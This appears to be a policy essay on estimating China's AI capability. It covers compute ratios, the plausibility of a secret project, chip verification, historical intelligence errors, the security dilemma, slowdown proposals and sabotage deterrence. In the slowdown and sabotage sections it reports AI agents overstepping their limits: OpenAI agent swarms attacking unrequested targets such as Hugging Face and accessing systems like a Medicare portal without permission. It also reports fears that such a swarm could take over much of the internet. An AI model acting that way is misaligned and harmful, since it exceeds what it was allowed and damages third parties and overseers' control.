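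A rival's researchers are harder to count than its buildings, but if they stop publishing, that can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals and inferred that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb. A careful government would avoid giving this clue by letting its researchers keep publishing on other topics, or by running the project inside a company whose public models explain why they work there. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* treats talent as one of the main inputs to AI but warns that reliable data on China are limited. Even an exact head count would reveal little about how capable the rival's model is, because a small team with good ideas can beat a large one.

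Spending gives a rough idea of the scale of a rival's AI effort. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and China's main players about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. For the period since 2022, Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* gives $865 billion against $67 billion, or 13 to 1. It adds that the Chinese figure may be too low because state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms share the spending. With spending spread across so many companies, a budget would also be easy to hide.

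Estimating a rival's compute from its spending also requires knowing the price it pays. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that American sanctions make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. At those figures, American companies would have bought about 6.4 times as much compute.

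Procurement requests show what a military wants to buy. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which covered more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. The military was seeking AI for command, surveillance, targeting and cyber operations, in some cases using DeepSeek's models. Public requests do not show how much compute the military uses, and it can keep its most sensitive orders out of them. Corvino estimates that surveillance, military and industrial AI together account for 45,000 H100-equivalents, but he is less confident in this figure than in any of his others because military use leaves almost no public trace.

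The remaining input is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so for seven months outsiders were comparing themselves with an older model. If both countries hold models back, the true lag is

true lag = measured lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose tests of released models show Chinese companies six months behind American ones. If American companies hold their models for four months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one, the true lag is nine months. If the holding times are reversed, the true lag is three months. A company that sells access loses revenue while it waits, which keeps most commercial delays to months. A military laboratory has no customers, so it might never release anything.

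### Where "16 to 1" comes from

A figure of roughly 16 to 1 for the American advantage in computing power circulated in late 2026. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, used it to compare the two countries' total AI computing power. Heffernan traces it to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and describes it more narrowly, as an advantage in training compute. In the think tank's analysis, that advantage alone would put American models about 13 months ahead. The measured lead was about half that, a difference the think tank attributed to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Heffernan gives a margin of error for the figure.

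That figure is too high for total compute. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an estimate based on customs records puts 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found shares of 75 and 15 per cent, but only among the systems in its dataset. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's data, cautions that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because much of China's computing is opaque. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and all Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent. That count leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent.

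| What the ratio compares | US to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres | 2.3 to 1 | SemiAnalysis, in Világgazdaság |
| AI supercomputers in one dataset | 5 to 1 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| AI compute by where the chips ended up | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute | 16 to 1 | Institute for Progress, in Heffernan |
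| Compute made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 1 or more | Institute for Progress |

A ratio of 16 to 1 is plausible for training compute. According to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI devoted about half of its compute that year to research and training. If the others did the same, the five had about 3 million H100-equivalents for research and training, or 24 times Corvino's estimate of 128,000 for China. Both numbers are uncertain enough that the true ratio could easily be 10 or 40.

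Production ratios are a better guide to the future than to what exists now, and they depend on policy. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in compute made in 2026 at 21 to 49 times if no AI chips reach China. With unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

### What one project could train

These ratios don't show what a government could do by pooling its country's chips in one project. In Corvino's estimate, China's training is divided among five big companies, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military-adjacent bodies. American compute is divided too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. A Chinese project that took a quarter of the chips inside China would have had about 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 386,000 OpenAI had used a year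 earlier.

An analyst can turn such a project into training compute by multiplying five numbers:

C = N × s × r × t × u

N is the number of chips in the country, s the share of them the project uses, r the peak speed of one chip, t the running time in seconds, and u the fraction of peak speed the run achieves. The inputs below are invented, except r, which follows from Epoch AI's figures for Horinger.

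- N = 2 million H100-equivalents
- s = 25 per cent, or 500,000 of them
- r = 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second
- t = 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds
- u = 20 per cent

The product is about 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations. The run would take 1.44 billion chip-hours, about 500 times what DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and nearly five times what Corvino thinks all of China uses for training in a year.

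The share and the efficiency are the inputs an outsider knows least about, so the table varies both and holds the stock, speed and running time fixed. Its entries are in units of 10²⁷ operations.

| Share of the stock | 10% efficiency | 20% efficiency | 30% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

The largest entry is 15 times the smallest, even though the analyst here knows the stock exactly. If the stock were as uncertain as ChinaTalk's total, that ratio would rise to 40.

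The corners of the table overstate the uncertainty somewhat, because they require both inputs to be extreme at once. If each range is a 90 per cent range and the errors are independent and proportional, the analyst should combine the logarithms as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√((ln 5)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.95, and e^1.95 ≈ 7

The 90 per cent range for training compute spans a factor of about 7, and its top is about 4.3 × 10²⁷. A planner who wants the absolute maximum would still use 6.2 × 10²⁷, at the risk of preparing for a project that is very unlikely to exist.

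These factors matter because more compute can put a project months ahead. If sixteen times the compute gives a 13-month lead, a factor of 7 gives about nine months and a factor of 15 about a year. An analyst who knew exactly which chips a rival had could therefore be wrong by most of a year about the model it trained on them. A project can also gain from better methods, distillation or stolen weights without using more chips, so a ceiling on its compute doesn't set a ceiling on its ability.

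### Could a leading project stay secret?

A secret Chinese project would need a very large share of China's chips to match OpenAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about as much computing power as ChinaTalk counted in all of China. The project would have no customers to serve, so it could match OpenAI's research and training with about 870,000 H100-equivalents, which is still nearly half the chips in the country. ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies would lose the use of those chips, so their services would suffer and the price of renting chips in China would jump.

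Outsiders might still misread the signs. According to Világgazdaság, rental prices for computing in China are rising anyway because AI agents use so much of it. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, 870,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, as much as eleven Horingers but less than 8 per cent of the 24 gigawatts that China's data centres already have. If the project were spread over many sites, a satellite would show only ordinary data centres in use, though the project's engineers would have to train across long distances.

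Secret chip factories are unlikely to bring China's output of AI chips close to Nvidia's, because Chinese chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much usable memory as all of China can supply in 2028. Huawei's output that year would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

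The best argument for a secret project is that it might not need to match OpenAI's budget. Epoch AI has found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A project that copied methods others had proved could skip many of those experiments. This would help it catch up cheaply, but would help much less with getting ahead, because it would then have no one to copy.

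Staffing is the weakest point of a project large enough to lead. It would need many of the few hundred engineers who have run very large training jobs, and most of them already work for companies that compete in public. Such a project is also less likely because Beijing appears uninterested in artificial general intelligence, as Chan (2026), of Brookings, told a House committee.

A secret general-purpose model ahead of the best American one is therefore unlikely. A secret model a few months ahead of China's public ones is much more plausible, since it would need no more than one company's chips and a decision not to publish. A specialised model is even easier to hide. Further training alone produced GLM-5.3's jump in hacking skill. A military laboratory could do something similar with an open-weight model and a small fraction of the country's compute, so chip counts are almost no help in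 ruling this out.

### Probability and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets writing standards for American intelligence analysts, ties terms for likelihood to percentages. "Unlikely" means a chance of 20 to 45 per cent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the agencies wrote in 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy behind its 2030 goal for AI.

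Analysts rate their confidence separately, as low, moderate or high, based on the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, to avoid confusing the two. For example, an analyst might write that China is very unlikely to have a secret general-purpose model ahead of every American one. A second sentence would then express moderate confidence in this judgement, because several estimates of China's chips roughly agree but there is very little public information about how its military uses them.

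ChinaTalk's chip count shows why planners need both a range and a statement of how confident the estimator is in it. The top of its 90 per cent range is less than three times the bottom, but Zakaria also says he would be shocked if the number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. The range depends on assumptions in which he has limited confidence, so a planner who reads only the range will be too sure of it. Low confidence is also a reason to spend money on finding out more, since one good source could change the estimate a lot.

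### What an agreement could verify

Governments could agree to replace some of this guesswork with records. A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and sellers would report every transfer. In the worked example, the registry would establish the stock, N. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security, already includes draft regulations for notifying the American government about AI chips.

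Inspectors could then check a small random sample of the chips to confirm that they are where their owners say. If 5 per cent of registered chips are missing from their declared sites, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. But sampling only works on registered chips. About half the compute inside China comes from Chinese-made chips, and an American registry would not include those unless Beijing cooperated.

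On-chip mechanisms could show what the chips are doing. Some recent Nvidia hardware supports confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip processes it and can produce a signed record of the software running. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress reported that confidential computing worked for a single rack of servers but was not robust enough for a whole cluster, and that leading chips were very vulnerable to physical attack. Physical attack is a worse problem for arms control than for ordinary security, because the inspected country owns the chips and can take them apart in private.

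States could also agree to declare large training runs. A threshold of 10²⁷ operations would cover seven of the nine runs in the table above. Inspectors would need a way to catch undeclared runs, and recognising training by its power use still requires a probe at the chip. In 2026, only record-keeping is ready for large-scale use. Washington could require a registry for American chips without Beijing's agreement. It could also require the checks on cloud customers that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 and ChinaTalk still advocates.

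Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that any agreement with China would be worse than none. They say courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They also believe that China favours limits because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

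Dodge and Hochberg's other objection is that there is nothing to inspect. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no visible change in anybody's inventory. (According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part that makes this argument.) The objection is strong against any treaty that limits how states use AI, but much weaker against a limit on very large training runs, which need hundreds of thousands of chips for months. Dodge and Hochberg also want Washington to deny China advanced chips, including "the chips already in the wild", and it could hardly do that without knowing where those chips are.

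Their warning about cheating is harder to answer. Inspectors exist because states cheat, so a history of violations is as much a reason for stricter inspection as for refusing a treaty. But the other powers knew about Germany's violations at the time and did nothing. Better chip records would not prevent that failure to act. Before relying on an agreement, a government would have to decide how it would respond if inspectors reported a breach.

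## What it costs to guess too high or too low

Declassified records let historians compare many American intelligence estimates with what rivals actually had. Some estimates were too high and others too low. Some of the overestimates helped to justify missiles the United States did not need, and one contributed to a war. The underestimates concerned an atomic bomb and the largest biological weapons programme ever built.

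### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American forecasts of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) then rose quickly. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, in December 1957 American agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototypes by mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought it could have 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960.

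*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a declassified memorandum, records what each agency forecast in 1960. In September 1961, after the first satellite photographs, the agencies cut their figures sharply in an estimate published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Forecast of Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
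|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

Historians now put the true number for mid-1961 below ten, so the CIA's forecast was at least 15 times too high. CIA (1975), the agency's own history, credits the estimates of late 1959 with a realistic date for the first deployment and with counting launchers, which mattered more militarily than missiles. But analysts still had no good way to know how many launchers there were.

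In a 1960 estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the analysts acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs and could not positively identify a single operational launching site outside the test ranges (CIA, 1960). They reasoned instead from what Soviet planners would need. They assumed that those planners could work out American military programmes fairly accurately from public sources and would order enough missiles to deal with them. The analysts realised that planners who trusted their missiles more would order fewer, but they expected Moscow to use "conservative assumptions in making so vital a calculation". American planners were therefore preparing for what the Soviet Union would build if it was also preparing for the worst.

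This is an example of mirror-imaging, assuming that a rival will reason and choose as you would. In 1961 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first-generation ICBMs and wait for a better one. Most of the missiles they did deploy could reach only Europe and other nearby regions, and the agencies had estimated that force much more accurately.

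The Air Force gave the highest figure both times. A high estimate of Soviet missiles strengthened its case for more bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed for the same money, gave the lowest figure. This doesn't prove that anyone deliberately skewed an estimate, since officers may sincerely worry most about the threat their own service exists to meet. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also had an incentive to exaggerate, and boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

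The error affected American procurement. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether the planned missile force was too large because officials had based it on an exaggerated estimate, and whether it might encourage a Soviet buildup. His questions had little effect, and that November the administration settled on 1,200 ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed 1,054. It would probably have built many of them anyway, so the estimate accounts for only some of the cost.

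### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, a search team of more than a thousand people, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme, although Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

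They had also treated the absence of evidence as a sign of concealment. United Nations inspectors visited several hundred sites before the invasion and found no stockpiles, but an analyst who was sure Iraq was hiding its weapons could explain every empty site as successful hiding. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

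The analysts' suspicion was understandable. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found an Iraqi nuclear programme far more advanced than intelligence agencies had believed, and the analysts didn't want Iraq to fool them again. Saddam also left some doubt about his weapons, partly because he feared looking weak to Iran.

The war killed nearly 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The Bush administration had started planning it before the estimate was written, so a better estimate might not have prevented the war, but would have made it much harder to justify.

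### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 24 August 1949, CIA analysts repeated their forecast that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that the forecasts had become less accurate as analysts did more work. In October 1946, with very little evidence, they had predicted a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953.

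The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. The Americans and British had bought up supplies elsewhere, and Western governments restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment. Analysts believed these controls were working. They didn't know that the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals, where the ore was poorer than in North America but good enough.

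Sources at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity can separate uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they discounted it because they estimated that the Soviets had too little ore for such a project.

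For what they called a worst case, the same analysts assumed that Soviet scientists would progress as fast as the Americans had, which gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. This was closer to an average case, because Soviet scientists had help from spies and captured Germans and knew for certain that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known. A July 1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive contains similar reasoning. Analysts had evidence of a completed plant for extracting plutonium, but suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

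Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, adds that three days before President Truman announced the test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for it. Truman knew about the test because Air Force planes had been collecting radioactive dust, and one of them found debris within days. The flights were a cheap precaution that worked even though the forecast was wrong. An accurate forecast would not have stopped the test, so the error mainly meant less time to prepare and a greater shock afterward. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

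The uranium mistake is a warning for anyone estimating China's AI from its supply of chips. Chinese developers also know that the leader's methods work, and they can copy some of them. The comparison has limits, because analysts have much better records of chip sales than they had of Soviet ore. But in both cases, a real, well-documented shortage can make analysts too confident that the rival cannot get around it.

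### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soon afterwards it expanded its own programme under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

American officials suspected a violation, particularly after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

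Mirror-imaging contributed to this error on both sides. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons seemed to have little use for them, and many Americans assumed Soviet leaders would see it the same way. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the American renunciation and thought they were catching up with a secret American programme, which did not exist.

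Nobody used the weapons against the West, so the underestimate did little harm. But if someone had, Western countries would have faced some strains they had prepared no treatment for. The case also resembles the one kind of secret AI project that counting chips can't rule out. Biopreparat's laboratories had a legitimate civilian purpose and looked ordinary from outside, as would a small team training an open-weight model further in hacking.

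### Do analysts usually guess too high?

After the missile gap, many Americans came to believe that their government habitually exaggerated Soviet strength. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, challenged this belief in 1974 by comparing the Pentagon's annual forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, starting in 1962, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. In most cases the true number was higher than the top of the forecast range.

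One estimate from that period supports him. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), the agencies saw no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons. This looked right for a while, and another declassified State Department estimate put Soviet ICBM launchers at only 205 to 235 in mid-1964. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500, well above the American total. But Wohlstetter's critics pointed out that he had started counting just after the missile gap, and had counted launchers. In the same years the agencies had overestimated other Soviet programmes, including missile defences.

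In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts write their own assessment from the same secret evidence the agency's analysts had used. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the best-known group, usually called Team B. It accused the CIA of mirror-imaging by assuming that Soviet leaders accepted nuclear deterrence as the Americans did. Team B thought Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

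Many of Team B's specific claims turned out to be wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, more than twice the actual number. When the group found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one. A later CIA review found that the agencies had also substantially overestimated the pace of Soviet modernisation between 1974 and 1986. But Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging was reasonable, and heeding it would have helped the agencies assess the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was growing at the time.

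Analysts have erred in both directions, so the record doesn't support a general rule that they guess too high. They guessed too low about the Soviet Union in 1949, too high in the late 1950s, too low in the 1960s and too high again from the mid-1970s. On Iraq, they guessed too low before 1991 and too high in 2002. Analysts who have just missed a threat have good reason to err the other way next time. This may explain part of the pattern, but a handful of swings is a small sample.

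It is better to judge missing evidence by how likely analysts would have been to find the thing if it existed. In September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. If they had an even chance of spotting any one site, and the chances were independent, they would miss both of two sites a quarter of the time and all of ten sites about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). Their empty searches therefore made a large undetected force very unlikely but did not rule out one or two more sites, and the top of their estimated range allowed for a few missed sites. By the same reasoning, finding no sign of a secret Chinese AI project is good evidence against a huge one but very weak evidence against a small, specialised one.

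### The security dilemma

A precaution can also make the rival more dangerous. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. Here is how it could work in AI:

1. Washington is unsure how good China's unreleased models are. As a precaution it builds more data centres and tells its leading companies to publish less.
2. Beijing sees more computing power and less openness. It can't tell whether Washington is protecting itself or preparing a bid for dominance, so it assumes the second.
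3. Beijing pools its chips and tells its own companies to stop releasing model weights.
4. American agencies can no longer download and test the best Chinese models. They take the new secrecy as proof that they were right to worry, and ask for more.

Neither government wanted an advantage at the start, and each ends up with a more capable rival that it understands less well.

Exaggeration makes this worse. Suppose that two countries each have 100 units of some capability and take turns responding to each other. Each wants to match what it thinks the other has, and each overestimates the other by 20 per cent. The first builds up to 120, the second to 144 and the first to 173. In general, each response multiplies the total by

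g = e × r

where e is the factor by which a government overestimates its rival and r is how much it wants relative to that estimate. If g is above 1 the race grows. A government that is content with 80 per cent of its rival's strength can overestimate by 20 per cent without starting a race, since 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. Two governments that both want to be ahead will race even if their estimates are perfect.

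Real governments don't react so mechanically. Wohlstetter argued that there had been no arms race in the usual sense, because American spending on strategic weapons fell during the 1960s while the Soviet Union kept building. China might likewise keep building data centres for economic reasons, whatever the United States does.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is milder when a rival can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Some AI precautions are easy to recognize as defensive, such as repairing the software that runs a power grid, which threatens nobody. A rival can't tell whether a model that finds software flaws is defensive, because the same model can help with repairs or attacks. A government that is unsure about its rival should spend first on repairs, which are useful even if its estimate of the rival is wrong and give the rival little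 reason to respond.

### How far can the leader slow down?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for American companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Slowing down would give researchers time to make models safer, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

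Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes slowing down at all because, he says, "whoever wins AI wins". In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump.

Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead over China would be enough. Qian also argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to believe China is about to catch up, and that many Americans mistake ambitions for achievements or resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Stories about star researchers returning to China are also misleading. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers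 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

I think Qian is right that a goal of "as far ahead as possible" can never be met and would justify postponing a slowdown forever. Her evidence on inputs is less reassuring, because the analysts of 1949 also had good reasons to think their rival lacked something essential.

Amodei's limit can be checked with some arithmetic. Let L be the lead in months, and d the share of any American slowdown that Chinese developers suffer too, because they learn from American models. The longest total delay D that the United States can accept before it loses its lead is

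D = L / (1 − d)

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead at 6 to 7 months. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, d is zero and the US could delay for at most about six and a half months without falling behind, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. If Chinese developers lose half as much progress as American developers do (d = 0.5), the limit is 13 months. A two-year delay would need d to be about 0.73.

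The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much China relies on following the United States. ChinaTalk, like the Institute for Progress, estimates that Chinese companies would be about twice as far behind without American work to follow. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If American companies kept developing models but released them later, the true gap might not shrink, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to learn from. These conclusions are plausible but uncertain, since nobody has seen how Chinese companies would perform without American models to follow.

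*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's lead in months matters less than its advantage in computing power, which the paper puts at 9 to 1. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5). The American company could then keep pace using less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety or for serving customers.

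Parrack's argument is weaker if Beijing pools its chips. A project with half the chips inside China would have had about half as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and by the same square-root rule OpenAI's research would have been only about 1.4 times as fast as the project's. He also accepts that a lead means little if China can steal the models. But slowing down would give American companies time to improve their security, so the risk of theft partly supports his argument.

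Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a small lead matters as much as Amodei thinks. Bauschard asks how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China's first reaction was hostile, with the state-run *Global Times* calling his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Because Amodei proposed a slowdown while also wanting the largest possible lead, Beijing could easily read a safety proposal as a plan to hold China back.

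So far the slowdowns are small compared with the lead, which is four months even in cyber skills. In November Amodei proposed that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The United States could adopt such a rule without first deciding how large a lead is enough.

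### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that the threat of force could keep rivals from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one country tried to build it first, its rivals would fear that the country might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. They could respond by sabotaging the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. If every government expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

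Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. But while a country with nuclear submarines can wait until after an attack to respond, because the submarines would survive, under MAIM a country has to act before its rival's AI project succeeds, since afterwards it may be too late. It must therefore judge how close a secret project is to success, as analysts failed to do with the Soviet atomic bomb in 1949.

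Worst-case beliefs make an early attack more tempting. Suppose that a government thinks there is a probability p that a rival's project will soon give it dominance. Let H be the harm that this would cause, and C the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile if

p × H > C

If a rival's dominance would be 50 times as bad as the consequences of sabotage, the government would attack whenever it put the probability of a breakthrough above 2 per cent. Even a breakthrough that American analysts would call "very unlikely" would be enough. If sabotage could start a nuclear war, its consequences might be nearly as bad as dominance, and the government would wait until it was almost certain. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on sabotage being relatively easy, because that makes the threat believable, but it also means a frightened government needs less evidence before it acts.

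If the country building the AI assumed the worst and expected sabotage, it would hide its project or spread it across many sites, and its rival would then know even less about its progress. Something like this happened after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack pushed Saddam into a larger, secret weapons programme. That programme surprised inspectors in 1991 and made analysts suspicious of Iraq in 2002.

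A rival could also mistake an accident for an attack. Parrack lists several systems that OpenAI's agents accessed without permission in 2026, including an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. If the agents had got into a Chinese company's training cluster instead, Beijing might well have taken it for American sabotage.

Overestimating a rival can also give a government less reason to start a project, if it believes the rival can detect and wreck any it starts. Sabotage doesn't always lead to war, either. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not respond with a military attack. But Iran was much weaker than the countries widely believed to be responsible, and China would have more ways to retaliate. Iran also went on to expand its enrichment programme.

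On balance, worst-case beliefs probably make MAIM less stable. They may discourage a government from starting a project, but once a project exists, they give the rival a reason to strike early and the builder a reason to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the arrangement needs care, and want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

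Openness would help most, because a government that can see a project is harmless has no reason to attack it. But openness would also show a saboteur where to strike. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also make an attack easier for a government to order.

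## Choosing the planning assumption

A planning assumption is the level of rival capability that a government tells its agencies to prepare for. It can be higher than the government's best estimate, much as engineers design a bridge to hold heavier lorries than they expect. The hard part is deciding how far above the estimate to set it.

Officials who have to choose a planning assumption hear conflicting claims about AI. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures and met nobody who felt able to predict the technology's effects or was sure of the best course. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both "this will end the human race" and "this can't add 4 digit numbers".

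### Planning for an enemy or for a task

Threat-based planning starts from a named enemy and a particular war. Planners describe the war, such as an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, calculate what it would take to win, and buy that, so they know when to stop buying. But forces designed for one war can be poorly suited to the next one, which is often a surprise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* lists the Gulf War, Kosovo, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraqi insurgency among the surprises.

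In 2001 the Pentagon announced a move to capabilities-based planning, as Paul Davis recounts in *Capabilities-based planning*. Davis worked on the method at RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the Pentagon. His *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* defines it as planning for a wide range of circumstances within a budget that forces choices. Planners first list plausible scenarios, mainly to stretch their imagination. Davis lists fifteen, from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to raids on drug lords. Planners then pick a few demanding tasks that recur across the scenarios, break each into its critical parts, and set a measurable standard for each part.

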